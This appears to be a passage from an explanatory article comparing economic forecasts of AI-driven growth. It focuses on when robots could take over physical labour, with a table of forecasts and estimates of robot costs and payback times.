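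Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number companies could increase through investment. This is a good criticism for office work, because the model limits the economy to a slowly growing supply of human labour. But a digital worker can't unload a trailer without a robot, so the change wouldn't directly relieve a shortage of physical labour. Coey acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

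Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. The blog expects this around 2030 and thinks Jones's slow future implies the 2040s or later. It argues that the steady increase in the length of tasks AI can complete will extend to physical work, and that the model's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the change. It adds that several markets on the forecasting site Manifold are somewhat closer to its view than to Jones and Tonetti's.

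Optimists disagree about what is left to solve. Binder thinks the hardware is already good enough and that robots need better control. Bayesian Investor thinks the software mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering. Warehouse robots have both software and hardware problems. They misjudge how far items will move, and their hands wear out quickly.

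Economists reply with an example from the history of computing. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, although its user is nowhere near that much more productive. US growth stayed at about 2 percent, though anyone who had foreseen the fall in the cost of computing might have predicted an economic transformation. The example shows that great progress in one kind of task can have a modest economic effect. It is less useful for predicting the effect of one type of machine that could do nearly all tasks, because computers never could.

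### The forecasts compared

The last column shows how each result changes if robots don't take over physical work when the forecaster expects.

| Forecast | Date | Assumption about physical work | Headline number | If physical work lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | AI can replace people in most work | Growth about ten times as fast is plausible | Much weaker case |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Robots play little part | Less than 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth | Little change |
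| GATE | 2025 | Automation follows computing power | Depends on the user's inputs; can be explosive | Slower growth |
| *The industrial explosion* | 2025 | AI directs people first, then robots | Ten times the physical output within a few years | First stage can still happen |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | March 2026 | All tasks automate at the historical pace | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Little change for decades |
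| Jones and Tonetti, computers | March 2026 | All machines improve like computers | Almost 10% growth by 2040 | No infinite income if some tasks always need people |
| Bayesian Investor | 2026 | General-purpose robots around 2030 | At least 30% growth by 2040 | Most of the acceleration comes later |
| Binder | August 2026 | Human-level AI can operate robots | Physical output doubles about every year | Explosion starts later or runs short of workers |
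| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Milestones don't require robots | 35–65% chance of automated white-collar work before 2028 | Little direct change |

### When would robots be cheap enough?

According to Anthropic's index, robots can do most physical tasks in at least some setting, but they are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

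The 40-year figure implies that the cost-competitive share grows by about 9 percent a year. For that share to reach 10 percent of tasks by 2030, when Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots, it would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year. Capability has also grown slowly. By Anthropic's measure, robots have each year become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, in 34 years they still couldn't do half of the physical work they can't do today.

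Past trends are weak evidence if AI changes how quickly robots learn, or if manufacturers start to build millions of them. Binder expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories produce it on the scale of cars. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would save $5,040 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At those speeds, the robot would take between 18 weeks and about 14 months to pay for itself, not counting maintenance and human help. That is still short enough for many companies to buy one.

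The case is much weaker at current prices, because two Digit robots doing one person's work would save little money even at 120 hours a week.
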